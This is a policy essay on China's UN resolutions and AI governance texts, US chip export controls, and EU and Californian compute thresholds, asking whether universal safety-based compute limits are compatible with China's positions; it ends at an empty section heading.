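# Chip and compute access in China's multilateral AI texts, and whether they leave room for safety-based compute limits

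## Compute limits, chip export controls and the terms of the dispute

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms. Developers of the largest AI models get it from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which of these chips Chinese buyers can buy. China has responded partly through diplomacy. In a series of international texts on AI, starting with its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it has opposed measures that keep other countries from developing the technology.

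During the same years, a different argument for restricting compute gained ground among researchers and some legislators. They worry that very large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, may produce systems that help people build weapons or that escape human control. They want governments to monitor such runs or ban the largest. An American export rule and a safety limit can cover the same chips and even use the same units, but an export rule targets particular countries, while a safety limit could apply to everyone, including Americans.

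### Why regulators look at compute

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary step of arithmetic. A training run's compute is the total FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because the totals are so large, they are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the case for regulating compute. AI systems have grown more capable as developers used more compute to train them. Chips are physical objects, unlike data and code, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse buyers, and only a handful of firms can make advanced chips. Anyone with the specifications can work out how much arithmetic a stock of chips can do. The paper compares compute with uranium. The comparison works for counting but less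 well for purpose, because the chips that train a frontier model can also forecast weather or render films, and an inspector cannot tell how chips are being used by counting them.

The largest training runs are visible because they need so many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 160,000 chips for a week, or more than 11,000 chips for fourteen weeks. The true number is probably higher, because real clusters often run well below peak speed. A cluster this large has to be built deliberately, and very few organizations could build one without their suppliers noticing.

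Still, compute is only a proxy for the dangerous capabilities that people fear. That treaty's drafters would rather limit systems by what they can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict this before training. Developers can also reach frontier capability while staying under a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, or using far more compute when the model answers questions. The last needs no extra training, and none of the thresholds surveyed in the paper count it.

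### Four instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties begin. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider may contest this, but its case must rest on what the model can and cannot do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

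The European threshold is in force. Duties on model providers began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, fine their providers and order a model off the market, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing that already applied. The technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the Commission's proposal failed to raise an "outdated" compute threshold (Euronews, 2025).

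California's threshold is ten times higher. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. These duties took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

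New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A draft bill from two House members would override state AI laws, including these, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

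Both thresholds are quickly becoming outdated. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's frontier training runs at about 3×10^26 FLOP, thirty times the European threshold and three times the Californian one, and finds that the figure has been growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year. A threshold that covered only a few leading developers when legislators chose it will soon cover many. Regulators also depend on what companies tell them, which weakens enforcement. None of the jurisdictions compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is right, or that a developer has disclosed every run.

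Crossing either line brings reports, assessments and possibly inspectors. It does not stop the run.

A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed, per training run or in total. So far, caps exist only in proposals, not in law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements and distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the eight give numbers. Their strict limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread that suggests there is little agreement about where danger begins. Two of them also cap computing speed, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second, which effectively limits the size of a data centre.

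The draft superintelligence treaty, which has the lowest of those caps, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring from 10^22. The drafters chose a ceiling slightly below the state of the art in August 2025, and their example of a model just over it is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3×10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level would therefore have stopped both Chinese and American laboratories.

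An export control, by contrast, is a state's rule that certain goods or technology may not go abroad without a licence. It doesn't limit how much of them the state's own companies can use. It may well set a numerical threshold, such as the speed above which a chip needs a licence, but whether a particular sale is lawful still depends on who the buyer is and where they are.

The fourth instrument is a check built into the chip itself. One design that engineers have proposed would confirm roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Other designs would have the chip keep a signed record of how much work it has done, or stop working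 until someone renews its licence. The same check could verify a cap that every country had agreed to or help one government police its export controls, so for a country whose chips are checked, much depends on who holds the keys. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions a proposal now before the US Senate to have the Commerce Department track AI chips so that they do not reach forbidden places.

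### American chip controls since 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-licensing arm of the US Commerce Department, required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then designed two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly. On 17 October 2023, the day before China published its Initiative, BIS extended the controls to such chips by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips by their total processing performance and performance per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Late in 2024, BIS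 added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, and more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The United States then loosened some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not the newest, under an arrangement that Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes as giving the United States 25 percent of the revenue. The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, promised case-by-case review and capped shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American users. The most advanced chips stayed off limits. The latest change,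 which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears that chips will be diverted, and formally rescinds most of the worldwide system of January 2025.

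Washington defends these measures on national security grounds. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the longer-term purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute they need for frontier models, military and civilian. China objects to that purpose. The revenue share also complicates the security argument, since a payment to the US government does not change what a buyer can do with a chip. The administration answered, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That may be true, but it is a commercial and strategic reason, unrelated to whether an AI system is safe.

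The November rule also shows that a compute threshold alone is little evidence that a rule is based on safety. The rule has a threshold, as the European and Californian laws do, but whether it applies also depends on the customer's country. A data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company triggers the new control, while one that rents them to a French company does not, even if both customers are training the same model.

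### Unilateral coercive measures

Chinese diplomats often call restrictions of this kind "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term much older than the dispute over chips. The General Assembly and the Human Rights Council have passed resolutions against such measures for decades. No treaty defines the term, but in 2015 an advisory committee of the Human Rights Council offered a working definition. It covers economic, trade or other measures that a state, a group of states or an international organisation takes without authorisation from the UN Security Council, to make another state change its policy or to put pressure on people and companies there.

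The United States, the members of the European Union and several of their allies vote against the regular human rights resolutions on the subject. They use the terms "sanctions" or "restrictive measures" and say these can be a lawful and legitimate tool of foreign policy, for instance against governments that abuse their own people. Most developing countries, Russia and China vote in favour. Some governments that vote in favour have also restricted exports themselves. China, for example, introduced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, in August 2023.

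It is debatable whether chip controls count as "unilateral coercive measures". They are plainly unilateral, since no UN body authorised them, but it is harder to say whether they are coercive. A coercive measure comes with a demand, and the target can end the measure by complying. American officials would say that the chip rules make no demand of Beijing and simply withhold a dangerous capability, as a government might refuse to sell missiles. A Chinese official could reply that the working definition also covers pressure on companies, that the rules reach into third countries to make foreign firms turn Chinese customers away, and that a country subject to such controls cannot tell denial from punishment. The term is useful in Chinese texts partly because they can use it without settling this question. A limit that all states had agreed by treaty would not be unilateral on any reading. If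 a group of states agreed a limit among themselves and then refused chips to everyone who stayed out, the same objection would apply.

### Equal rules and equal effects

Much of the dispute is about what it means to treat countries alike. A limit is formally non-discriminatory if the same rule applies to every country, and substantively non-discriminatory if its effects also do not favour the countries already ahead. Trade lawyers similarly distinguish discrimination in law from discrimination in fact.

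Suppose one country has 100 large AI data centres, another has 10, and a treaty forbids both to build any more. The same rule applies to both countries, but it makes the tenfold lead permanent. A treaty that instead allowed each country 50 centres would also apply one rule to both, but the leader would have to close half of its centres while the other country could build 40 more. Both treaties are formally non-discriminatory. Only the second could pass the substantive test, though the leader would probably call that treaty unfair.

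American chip controls fail even the formal test of equality because they treat buyers differently depending on their country, so the objections to them in Chinese texts are unsurprising. A universal safety limit is harder to judge. It passes the formal test because it applies the same rule to every country, but it may still leave countries unequal in practice, depending on where the limit is set and what happens to the chips and models they already have. Whether a Chinese text leaves room for such a limit therefore depends on which kind of equality it calls for.

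### Three texts that bind nobody

Three documents set out most of China's position. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023, is one government's proposal. It did not require other states to sign, and China can revise it at any time. China drafted General Assembly resolution 78/311, on helping countries build AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can recommend such measures to its members but cannot oblige them to act. The Chinese government issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan is not a treaty, and attending the conference did not commit anyone to it.

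These texts are still different kinds of evidence. China did not have to negotiate the wording of the Initiative or the Action Plan, so they show the position it wants to present publicly. The resolution shows what every UN member, including the United States, was willing to let pass, and that usually means softer wording. Adoption without a vote means only that no delegation asked for one, and a government may have many reasons for not asking besides agreeing with every line.

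None of the three texts prevents China from signing a treaty that limits compute or obliges it to sign one. They matter as a public record. Because China has told a hundred developing countries that it opposes barriers to AI, it will find some limits easier to defend to them than others, and its negotiators will reuse their earlier wording.

The question is then whether anything in these texts, or in the ones that followed in July 2026, would rule out a compute limit that states proposed to prevent dangerous AI and that applied equally to every country. Such a limit could be a threshold or a cap. The answer depends on the texts' wording, including what they don't mention, and it may differ between a duty to report and an outright ban. Whether the Chinese government would agree to be bound is a separate matter, which depends more on its interests, its distrust of American motives and its own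 view of the dangers than on anything it has published.

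## 2021 to 2024: China's UN resolutions on the peaceful use of technology

China's objection to technology barriers is older than its AI diplomacy. In 2021, two years before the Global AI Governance Initiative, it made a broader complaint to the UN General Assembly that some governments were using the fight against weapons proliferation to keep developing countries from buying technology they needed for peaceful purposes. The Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject that year and updated versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

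The dispute is about dual-use technology, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A pesticide factory may need the same chemicals as a nerve gas plant, and a fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a pathogen. Governments therefore require licenses to export dual-use technology and sometimes refuse them. Many of these controls are based on three treaties: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each treaty also commits its members to cooperate for peaceful purposes, and China built its resolution on that commitment.

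### Three versions of one resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted the first version, resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, in 2021. It reaffirmed that all states must meet their disarmament and non-proliferation duties. It also recognised every state's "inalienable right" to exchange equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful purposes as fully as possible, and noted "with concern" that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. The Assembly considered the best answer to proliferation to be agreements that are "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory". The 2022 and 2024 versions kept this phrase unchanged.

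The Assembly's request to states was milder. It urged them to promote peaceful cooperation and to drop restrictions incompatible with their obligations, all "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". A government that thinks its export controls are lawful can accept that paragraph without changing them. Neither this version nor the next two define "undue".

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The result shows that China could win a vote on the subject over Western opposition, but it is weak evidence of a world consensus because fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted in favour. China had 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan and Cuba, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). India, Brazil, South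 Africa and Indonesia were not among them. By 2024 the number of co-sponsors had grown to 34, according to the report of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security.

The General Assembly had already called for common rules in 2002. Resolution 57/54, which India sponsored, urged states to negotiate universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines for transfers of dual-use technology. It assumed that governments would keep controlling such transfers, and called for all interested states to help write the rules. United Nations voting records show that on 3 November 2021, the day the First Committee divided over China's resolution, it adopted an Indian resolution with the same title as 57/54 without a vote. The committee could therefore agree on a text about technology and security.

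China revised its resolution in 2022, as General Assembly resolution 77/96 of the same title, and again in 2024, as resolution 79/80. Some clauses changed considerably.

| Subject | 76/234 (2021) | 77/96 (2022) | 79/80 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to exchange technology | "in accordance with relevant international obligations" | No such condition in this clause | No such condition; a separate clause adds "equal rights of all States" |
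| Export restrictions | "undue restrictions" on developing countries | The same | "undue and increasing restrictions" on member states, especially developing countries |
| Groups that coordinate export controls | Open to all states; no restrictions on what developing countries need for peaceful development | The same | "transparent and inclusive"; no "undue" restrictions |
| Next step at the UN | A report by the Secretary-General | More dialogue | Dialogue, possibly leading to "guiding principles" |

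In 2021, the right in the first row was subject to states' treaty duties. From 2022 the clause had no such limit, although the paragraph on what states should do still protected non-proliferation obligations. The later wording would be more useful to a diplomat who wanted to resist a new restriction on technology.

The 2024 changes made China's text harder on governments that restrict technology alone and easier on those that coordinate. For the first time, the Assembly included unilateral coercive measures "that violate international law" among the restrictions that worried it, along with attempts to impose them through export control groups. It also dropped a demand that those groups could never have met. Read literally, the earlier clause meant that no developing country should face any restriction on technology it needed for peaceful development, however doubtful the buyer. In the new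 clause, the Assembly rules out only undue restrictions and accepts that the groups act within "their respective mandates".

The UN's role stayed small throughout. The Assembly offered a forum for discussion alongside existing regional and bilateral channels, but it never proposed a UN body to approve or overrule export decisions. In 2024 it presented "guiding principles" only as one possible way forward, "as appropriate", which is weaker than the negotiations it had urged in 2002.

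### What the opponents objected to

At the Assembly's request in 2021, the UN Secretary-General published a report of the same title (2022) that collects replies from 32 governments and the European Union. The critics among them mostly defended the export control groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. These are informal groups whose members agree on lists of sensitive items, but each member makes its own licensing decisions.

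Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, gave the fullest defence of the export control groups. In August 1984, amid allegations that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, Australia put controls on eight chemicals that Iraq was seeking. Fourteen other countries adopted similar controls, but their rules differed and buyers exploited the differences. The fifteen countries met in June 1985 to align their lists. Australia wrote that it knew of no evidence that cooperation in the groups had ever led a state to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. It said members refuse a sale only when their own authorities see an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a programme for weapons of mass destruction.

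Australia also thought the resolution could backfire. Members exchange confidential information about front companies and suspicious buyers. If they had to open these discussions to every state, including states seeking such weapons, they would share less. Licensing officials would then know less about each buyer and refuse more sales, including harmless ones. Australia saw the resolution as a threat to sovereignty as well, since every state has the right to regulate its own exports.

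Belgium replied that export controls had a minimal effect on trade and that it saw no need for a new framework. Canada called the charge of undue restrictions "simply untrue" and accused the resolution's supporters of politicising technical work. Both pointed to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every UN member to have effective export controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. Canada added that three comprehensive reviews of that resolution had found no undue restrictions.

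Among supporters, Belarus accepted the groups as an important part of international security but complained of unilateral coercive measures, including pressure on exporters in third countries. Cambodia wanted unrestricted exports for peaceful uses and an end to double standards. But it also wanted common standards and regulations modelled on the UN Charter and the World Trade Organization, so it was not asking for an end to all rules.

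Each side later cited the Secretary-General's report as proof. According to the United Nations, the Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union in the 2022 debate, said that the report contained no evidence of "excessive or undue" controls. Two years later China's foreign ministry wrote that it contained many specific examples of such controls. The Secretary-General had made no finding either way. He had passed on governments' replies, and each side cited the ones that supported its position.

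Australia makes a strong case, but only for export control groups that list goods by consensus and refuse sales because of a suspected weapons programme. All the replies were in by the end of May 2022, more than four months before the first American chip controls, which Washington imposed alone and aimed at particular countries. A government could accept everything Australia wrote about the control groups and still think the chip rules discriminatory.

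### China's case in its own words

In October 2024, before the vote on the third version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024). Much of it reassures governments that feared for their export controls. The ministry wrote that "necessary" controls help to stop proliferation, reduce security risks and create a stable environment for development. It added that states have the sovereign right to control dual-use goods and that the resolution had never denied this. China needs that right as much as any other state, because it licenses its own exports of gallium and germanium.

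The ministry then said that restrictions should not undermine a state's right to peaceful use. It derived that right from the right to development and said it was not a mere "byproduct" of meeting non-proliferation obligations. On this account, the right does not depend on compliance with the weapons treaties. This is a stronger claim than the bargain in the NPT, under which a state's peaceful nuclear trade must conform to its promise not to seek weapons. If access to technology is part of development, anyone who wants to restrict it for a new reason has to show why that reason should prevail.

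According to China, "a certain country", in context the United States, had defended its export controls by saying that they affected less than one percent of world trade and that it denied only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replied that this one percent was the cutting-edge part, and that most of the denials fell on developing countries and would keep them at the low end of the global division of labour. The first point is fair, because the value of trade is a poor measure of how much a missing machine harms a chipmaker. The ministry gave no figures to support the second.

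The ministry also argued that China's resolution agreed with the export control groups' own principles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, includes a commitment not to target any state or group of states. The ministry contrasted this with what it described as an American wish to rebuild CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated embargoes on communist countries during the Cold War. China belongs to only one of the four groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so when it asks for every state to have a say in export control rules, it is asking for itself as well as for developing countries in general.

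The ministry's list of main changes for 2024 included the new language on coercive measures but left out the concession to the control groups. More seriously, the paper has no test for when a control is "necessary". If each government decides for itself, the United States can call its chip controls necessary and China can disagree, as they do now. China's answer is that the groups should explain why they are tightening controls and listen to outsiders, and that developing countries should help write the rules. That would produce more discussion, but no decision that binds a government that remains unconvinced.

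### From dual-use goods to AI

None of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 resolutions mentions AI, chips or computing power. The working paper comes a little closer, because its list of fields where countries need access to technology includes electronics and communications as well as the nuclear, biological and chemical fields.

China made the link to AI clearer in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes a new chapter on emerging fields that covers outer space, cyberspace, AI and technology controls. In the white paper, China also opposed the abuse of national security and export controls to restrict developing countries' peaceful uses of technology. It thus combined this old complaint with its proposals for governing AI in one statement of arms control policy. That policy also covers AI in weapons, a separate subject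 from who may buy chips for civilian use. In a paper submitted the same month to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025), a UN forum on conventional weapons, China pointed to its proposals for regulating military applications of AI.

The First Committee adopted the fourth resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's account, which closely follows the earlier versions in calling for a balance between development and security, a stronger UN role, and no restrictions that conflict with international obligations. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December. This time the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, began with AI, saying its rapid development was widening the gap between North and South. According to 万 and 曹's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), he called the resolution an expression of developing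 countries' legitimate demands and condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" (科技铁幕).

In 2022, Australia suggested that states discuss technology and development in a less sensitive forum than the disarmament committee, such as the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Discussing AI there has not produced agreement. On 25 November 2026, the Second Committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

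### How far the precedent carries

China's argument about peaceful use works because the three treaties define which uses are not peaceful. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and in amounts that fit that purpose. An official who refuses a sale can cite the forbidden use, the buyer can try to show that the chemicals are for something else, and inspectors can visit the factory.

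In the 2025 white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 701 inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial plants, and says that no other member has received more. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, but it also shows that China will let foreign inspectors into civilian factories under a treaty that applies the same ban to every member. China supports a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons, which are not subject to such inspections. The chemical convention is also a precedent for restricting trade with non-members, since it bars members from selling them some of the listed chemicals.

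AI has no comparable treaty, and states are far from writing one. In 2025 the United States voted against even a General Assembly resolution on military AI because its delegation feared "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Without a shared definition of what is forbidden, "peaceful use" covers nearly everything a civilian company might do with a chip.

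A treaty like the older ones would also fail to address loss of control. Those treaties are meant to stop diversion, in which someone takes material from a civilian plant to make a weapon. A terrorist who used an AI model to design a pathogen would be doing something similar. But a company could cause a loss of control while training a purely commercial model with no military customer. By the standards of China's resolutions, that training run is a peaceful use. A cap on it would restrict peaceful use directly, and its defenders would have to argue that some civilian activities are too dangerous for anyone.

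Nuclear safety is a closer parallel than non-proliferation because it deals with accidents at civilian plants. China belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires governments to regulate their reactors and report to one another on how they do so. The convention does not limit the size or number of reactors, so it offers little precedent for a compute cap, but it does support something like a compute threshold with reporting duties.

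The NPT complicates China's insistence on non-discrimination. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, is one of the five. It denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992, but now defends it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote its report to the treaty's 2026 review conference in a common format agreed among the five nuclear powers. In the white paper, China accuses the United States, Britain and Australia of double standards over their nuclear submarine deal, but accepts the division between the five and everyone else as the starting point.

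China can therefore accept an unequal treaty, at least if the treaty favours it and commits the favoured states, on paper, to negotiate disarmament. Its position on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, suggests how it interprets "nondiscriminatory". The white paper supports a "multilateral, nondiscriminatory, and internationally verifiable" ban on producing more fissile material for weapons, provided that the negotiations take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and include all the key countries. A ban on new production alone would bind every country equally but leave the United States and Russia with far larger stocks than China's. In the terms used for compute, such a ban would be formally but not substantively non-discriminatory.

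The analogy with AI fails because of which countries would be allowed to train the largest models. A compute treaty modelled on the NPT would let a few leading countries, perhaps including China, train them and forbid the rest from doing so. Chinese laboratories might benefit, but most of the governments that co-sponsored China's resolutions would be excluded.

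## October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third forum for China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme in Beijing. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before. On the day of the speech, China's commerce ministry called the new controls "improper", the Associated Press (2023) reported. According to China Daily (2023), the ministry also accused the United States of overstretching national security and of "unilateral bullying".

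The Initiative was probably not a reply to that particular rule. Governments rarely clear an eleven-point text for a head of state overnight, and Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had used phrases very similar to its harshest ones in July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. American chip controls had been in place for nine months by then, so most diplomats would have understood that he meant the United States.

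In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang also asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including those on information security and the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN issued it a week later as document A/78/565, marked "Original: English". The Arabic version has the same mark (United Nations, 2023). Most foreign diplomats therefore know the Initiative from the English text, which differs from the Chinese.

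### Two sentences in two languages

China objects to obstruction in the last two sentences of the fourth of the eleven proposals. The table shows the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs beside the ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 以意识形态划线或构建排他性集团 | drawing lines by ideology or building exclusive groups | "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" |
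| 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development | "to obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
| 利用技术垄断和单边强制措施 | using technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures | "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| 制造发展壁垒 | creating development barriers | "creating barriers" |
| 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" |

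The first two rows form one sentence and the other three form the next. The word 恶意 ("maliciously") appears once in each Chinese sentence, and the English leaves it out both times. Chinese lawyers also use it for bad faith, for instance when someone registers a trademark only to block its real owner. The first English sentence keeps some sense of purpose, because the groups form "to obstruct" others, but the second keeps none. Two smaller differences are that "disrupting" a supply chain covers more than cutting it off, and that the English doesn't specify what the barriers block.

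The translators could have used "maliciously". China's own English version of Zhang's July speech, preserved as AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has "maliciously obstruct", as does the meeting record in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). In the English Initiative, "malicious" describes only what terrorists, extremists and organised criminals might do with AI. China may have wanted a politer text for foreign governments whose support it was seeking.

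Loose translation is at least as likely an explanation. The English also omits a demand that companies selling AI abroad accept the jurisdiction of the buyer's courts and laws, and it shortens "technological advantages in AI" to "AI technologies". The Chinese and English versions of Zhang's July speech differ in a similar way. According to the UN's Chinese record, Zhang attacked "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the American government's own description of its narrow but strict technology controls. Both English versions have only "exclusive clubs" there. China has not corrected the difference in the Initiative. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, reprints both versions in a single file, with 恶意 still in the Chinese and no equivalent in the English.

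### A kind of measure or a motive

Suppose a dozen countries agree to limit the size of their own training runs because they fear losing control of the resulting systems, and stop selling advanced chips to any country that won't accept the same limit. Under the English wording, China could object that these countries have formed a group and intend to obstruct others, since the limit works by obstruction. Their only defence would be that the group isn't "exclusive" because any country can join. The Chinese wording gives them a second defence, that they acted out of fear rather than malice.

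The Chinese text is therefore harsher in tone than the English but narrower in scope, because it condemns only obstruction with a bad motive, while the English condemns a kind of measure regardless of motive.

This may read too much into one adverb. China did not write the Initiative as a statute, and 恶意 ("maliciously") may be there only for emphasis. Chinese officials routinely apply the word to American chip policy. Ma (2025), in *US's suppression on China's semiconductor industry hinder development of global semiconductor industry*, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian complained in February 2025 of "malicious blocking and suppression" of China's semiconductor industry. Later that year, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation*, said much the same of American measures against Chinese chips and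 AI. If the word is only an intensifier, the two versions condemn the same things.

If it does set a test, each government would have to judge motives for itself, because China named no court or other body to do so. The United States said its chip controls were meant to counter military uses such as hypersonic missiles, but Chinese officials still called them malicious. In the July speech, Zhang had accused certain developed countries of obstructing others "under different pretexts" in pursuit of technological hegemony. If a government cited safety as its reason for denying chips to China, China would probably call that a pretext too.

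Restrictions that a government places on its own AI laboratories would be better evidence of its motive. If an American administration capped its laboratories' computing power and let foreign inspectors check, it would show its sincerity by giving up some of its own capacity, and China would find it harder to sustain the charge of malice. The chip controls offer no such evidence, because they don't restrict American training runs.

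The word "maliciously" hardly matters for a limit that every country has agreed to. A treaty open to all is neither exclusive nor unilateral, and in both languages the second sentence opposes only unilateral coercive measures and technological monopolies. China could still argue that a treaty protected a monopoly, for example if it let a few American companies keep models larger than anyone else could now train. Otherwise neither sentence applies to a universal limit. The dispute over "maliciously" concerns a coalition that acts before everyone has agreed, which is how many proposals for compute limits would have to begin.

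### What China left out

Neither version of the Initiative mentions chips (芯片), computing power (算力), semiconductors or export controls, or uses the word "blockade" (封锁), which Chinese officials often use for American chip policy. The nearest term is the "global AI supply chain", which includes chips but also the machines that make them, cloud services, software and perhaps data.

The omission was deliberate, since the commerce ministry was attacking the semiconductor rule by name on the same day. General wording helps China because it covers whatever Washington may restrict next and appeals to governments that have no chip industry but worry about being shut out of AI. It also lets China complain about the United States without naming it in a document that China wants other countries to endorse.

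The Global AI Governance Initiative's silence on compute leaves unclear whether China would accept a compute limit. China did not claim a right to any amount of compute or to buy any particular chip, and it gave no sign of having considered that regulators might measure compute. The Initiative also does not mention training runs, and its proposals on risk cover "AI technologies" in general.

### Clauses that a safety limit could cite

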